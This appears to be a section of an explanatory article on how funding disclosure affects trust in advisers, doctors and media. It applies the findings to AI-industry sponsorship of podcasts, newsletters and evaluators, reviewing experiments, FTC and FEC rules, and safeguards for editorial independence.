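Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested whether people recognise native advertising, which looks like a publication's own articles. In their first experiment, 242 people saw a page with two stories. One was an advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. Every version of the advertisement was labelled, but only 17 people (7%) identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

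Readers were seven times more likely to recognise the advertisement if the label included "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used a phrase such as "brand voice" or "presented by". In a second experiment, which used eye tracking, 40% of people looked at a label at the top of the page, compared with 90% for one in the middle and 60% for one at the bottom. Only 17% identified the article as advertising, so many people must have looked at the label without understanding it.

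These results are about ten years old, and readers may have become more alert since. A podcast advert is also easier to spot if the host stops the conversation to read it. But the podcast by The Atlantic's chief executive carries the line "Produced in collaboration with PwC", which is much closer to "presented by" than to "advertising".

### Worse advice after a warning

Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes it in full. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote suggested values for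 the estimators.

Some advisers earned more if the estimate of a jar's contents was accurate, and others if it was too high. In half the groups where advisers gained from high estimates, they had to disclose this in large bold type under their suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
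|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict inflated their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and that difference could have been chance. They made larger errors than estimators who didn't know. They also earned less, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

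The students, however, tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess to almost exactly the right value. Individual guesses were still further off, probably because people who distrusted the advice had little else to go on. The evidence that disclosure made the advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led estimators to overvalue the jars.

A second experiment avoided this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when they didn't disclose this and $255,000 when they did. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which made their estimates more accurate, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's pay in much the same way as before.

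*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned people, or they may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. A podcast host on a flat fee has little reason to exaggerate, because the fee doesn't depend on what listeners believe. But a host who has disclosed a sponsor might still feel less obliged to ask that sponsor's executives hard questions.

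Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. In experiments reviewed in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), it did so when advisers had a reputation to protect, when people could punish bad advice, or when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own findings, but the objection fits podcasts well, because listeners can't easily tell whether a gentle interview reflects the sponsorship or the host's honest opinion.

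A host, however, may need listeners' trust for years, while the students were anonymous and played only a few rounds. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to consider. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### When doctors learn who paid

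People can't tell from a disclosure, even an honest one, how much less to believe. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a study of 269 doctors who read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and its funding statement, which named a drug company with ties to the lead author, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was missing.

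According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors were good at telling strong methods from weak ones, but they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) recounts that the doctors marked down even large, well-designed trials if a company had funded them. This worried the researchers, who thought credibility should depend mainly on rigour.

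NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors' scepticism. Some scepticism was justified, because even a rigorous trial can compare a company's drug with a weak rival. The article also mentions that the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Knowing this may have made them pay more attention to the funder than they would at work.

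In two later studies, participants weren't told the purpose, and disclosure had no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French GPs each a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. On a 0–10 scale, confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' financial ties. Both differences could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

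Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. Yet they scored the statement that a drug company can influence results at 8 out of 10 on average. They seem to have believed that funders can influence results in general, without applying that belief to this trial.

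A reader can therefore trust sponsored work too much or reject work that deserves some trust. Suppose half of all new drugs are better than the old ones. Independent trials favour 80% of the better drugs and 20% of the rest, while company trials favour 90% and 40%. A favourable independent trial then raises the chance that a drug is better from 50% to 80%. A favourable company trial raises it to

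0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%.

A doctor who ignores who funded the trial will be too confident, at 80%, while one who disregards the trial altogether will stay at 50% and lose useful evidence. Nobody has measured the figures needed to do this calculation for AI podcasts, so listeners have to guess how much to discount what they hear.

Viewers who watch TBPN exactly as they did before OpenAI bought it risk trusting it too much. Anyone who dismissed NBC's story about OpenAI's legal tactics after learning who paid the reporter trusted too little, because OpenAI had complained about the funding but not the reporting.

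### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices paid endorsements. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover any promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. An endorser must disclose a tie to the seller if the tie might affect how much people trust the message and a significant minority of them wouldn't expect it. Such ties include money, free products and early access.

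The disclosure has to be hard to miss. A spoken endorsement should come with a spoken disclosure, and a note on a creator's profile page isn't enough. But the FTC (2025) says an endorser doesn't have to give full details of the tie, so followers may not learn whether a creator received $500 or $500,000.

The FTC doesn't let an endorser replace a disclosure with an independence disclaimer. In its answers to common questions, it considers a YouTuber who gets free knives from manufacturers and is sure they don't affect the reviews. The FTC advises disclosing the gifts anyway, because they may affect how the audience sees the reviews. If a website sells places in its product rankings, a disclosure won't make the rankings acceptable.

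These rules clearly apply to the creators whom Google and Microsoft pay to demonstrate AI tools. A creator with a deal to endorse Gemini should also disclose it when criticising ChatGPT. An AI company that pays an organisation to run a test should disclose the payment if it advertises the score. The Guides don't have the force of law, but the FTC can take action over deceptive advertising, usually against the advertiser.

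The FTC's disclosure rules mostly don't cover general sponsorship. Listeners know that companies pay for podcast adverts, so the host doesn't have to point it out. The rest of the episode usually isn't an advertising message, and the host doesn't have to reveal what share of the show's income comes from AI companies. In one FTC example, a tennis player who wears a sponsor's clothes on a talk show needn't disclose the deal if nobody mentions the clothes. The FTC does warn that a review could be deceptive if the reviewer makes it more favourable because the company bought an advert, but somebody would have to prove the connection.

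#### Political messages

The FTC's definition of a product includes a company or an industry, so a paid video praising AI companies might count as an endorsement. One urging Congress to override state AI laws probably would not, because the FTC has no authority over political advertising. The posts defending Nvidia's chip sales to China are harder to classify, because they promoted both a policy and a company's business. Model Republic believes a marketing company called Urban Legend organised them.

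The Federal Election Commission (FEC) could regulate political posts, but it exempted paid influencers when it updated its internet rules in 2023. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) describes Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that offered creators $8,000 a month and banned them from disclosing it. Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked the FEC in October to require a disclaimer on paid posts, but the FEC had not done so when Weber wrote in July 2026.

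State rules have done little to fill the gap. California requires creators to disclose payments from campaigns, but its regulator investigated undisclosed paid posts for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor and closed the case without fines (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*). At least one creator Steyer paid did follow the rule. Shaka Smith's video began, "This is an ad, and honestly, I wish more political content said that first" (Austin, 2026, *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*).

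NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) found that 35% of the TikTok influencers in its sting operation agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. These cases concern candidates, not AI, but creators who took Build American AI's money to talk about China would face the same weak disclosure rules.

### Safeguards that change the terms

Disclosure leaves the funding and the contract unchanged, while other safeguards change who pays, who decides or what outsiders can see. The evidence for most of these safeguards is indirect, and none blocks every way funders can exert influence.

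| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a funder | All pressure that comes with its money | Its control of access, and pressure from other funders | Lost income |
| Capping a funder's share of income | Fear of losing its support | Its choice of recipients and topics | Turning down part of a large offer |
| Pooling money under an independent chooser | The funder's choice of recipients, and fear of offending it | The chooser's own preferences | Slower decisions and extra staff |
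| Multi-year grants | Fear of losing support, until renewal approaches | The funder's choice of recipients and topics | The funder can't easily drop poor work |
| Published contracts | Hidden approval rights | Pressure that nobody writes down | Some funders will walk away |
| A right to publish without approval | The funder's power to block or change the text | Self-censorship and fear of losing access | The company may share less |
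| Open data | Biased or mistaken analysis | The choice of question | Privacy and security risks |
| An outside observer | Hidden interference during the work | Whatever the observer can't see | Time, money and the company's consent |

Refusing funding is the most thorough of these safeguards when money is the main tie. But it can strengthen the selection effect, as it does when creators turn down AI deals, and it does little to make evaluators independent, because they rely on AI companies mainly for access.

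Capping the share of income that any one company can provide costs less. Suppose a newsletter has $900,000 in other income and sets the cap at 10% of the total. It can accept $100,000 from an AI company. If it then loses half of its other income, the limit falls to $50,000, and it has to give up half the sponsorship just when it needs money. This cap also doesn't prevent dependence on the industry, because ten AI companies could still provide all the income. A cap on the industry's total share would be safer, as Kiplinger's treatment of its many fund advertisers suggests.

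Multi-year grants reduce the immediate cost of offending a funder. If a recipient gets $100,000 a year and has to ask for renewal each time, a harsh report in the first year could cost it $200,000 over the next two. If the funder has committed $300,000 for all three years, the recipient loses nothing until the grant ends. This works only if the funder can't cancel the grant. The recipient may still become more cautious in the third year, when it applies again.

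Pooling money can remove funders entirely from the decision about whom to support, but the people who decide must be independent in practice. A government fund is preferable on that count to one run by the companies' own industry body. An intermediary such as the Tarbell Center shares some of its donors' concerns about AI, so it limits their control over individual stories more than it limits the selection effect.

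A right to publish without approval may cost no money, but a company may share fewer secrets if it can't veto the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is encouraging because four companies shared internal models without having a veto. Publishing the contract makes it easier to believe that the right exists. In medicine, public protocols would have let readers see which authors' claims of freedom to publish didn't match those protocols.

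Open data and outside observers help most with research. Other scientists could have checked Meta's election study more easily if they'd had its data, though publishing the data might have exposed users' private information. Publishing the questions and answers from AI tests creates another problem, because companies could train their models on them. An observer can watch for interference without revealing secrets, but may be unable to tell whether a company has withheld data, as Michael Wagner found at Meta.

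For podcasts and newsletters, limits on income from AI companies probably do the most good, because they don't need a sponsor's permission to publish. Evaluators should care more about the right to publish and the freedom to announce their work when it begins.

### Five questions for three promises

The same five questions can be asked about any recipient, and are applied here to OpenAI's promise of editorial independence to TBPN, METR's funding rules and Understanding AI's advertising policy.

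| Question | TBPN | METR | Understanding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipient? | OpenAI, by buying it | Donors choose to fund it, and AI companies choose to give it access | Sponsors, but the newsletter rejects companies it is likely to cover |
| What share of income is at stake? | All of it | None from AI companies, apart from free tokens | The policy gives no figure and sets no cap |
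| Who can block publication? | The hosts have editorial control on paper, but OpenAI owns the show | It varies, and OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report | Only the newsletter, under its policy |
| Who can end the arrangement? | OpenAI can close the show, and the hosts can resign | Donors can stop giving, and companies can stop sharing models | A sponsor can stop buying adverts, and the newsletter can stop selling them |
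| What can an outsider verify? | The ownership, the guests and the broadcasts, but not the clause | The named donors and published reports, but not earlier drafts | The adverts and their labels, but not private conversations |

OpenAI's promise is the weakest of these safeguards. It may be sincere, and the hosts may be free to say whatever they like, but viewers have to trust the company that pays the hosts. OpenAI could strengthen the promise by publishing the clause, protecting the hosts from dismissal over their coverage, and naming somebody outside the company who can enforce both.

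METR's rules deal well with money from AI companies. Some of its donations also come through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, whose donors don't all choose METR directly. But METR's funding page lists most supporters without amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much METR would lose if one withdrew. The page also doesn't give the value of the free tokens. Because METR depends on the companies for access, a standing right to publish its conclusions would protect its independence more than another restriction on donors would.

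Understanding AI does best, partly because its task is easier, since it can write about a new model without seeing it before release. It also bars sponsors from advertising on stories related to their lobbying interests, a rule that could apply to a company that builds no AI but wants a law about it. If it published the shares of its income that come from advertising and from its largest sponsor, readers could judge how much it would lose by offending a sponsor.

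The questions are just as useful for people who take money from groups that warn about AI. The Future of Life Institute's published terms leave open whether it reads creators' scripts in advance. A creator it funds could settle that by publishing the agreement, and could also disclose how much of the channel's income comes from the grant.
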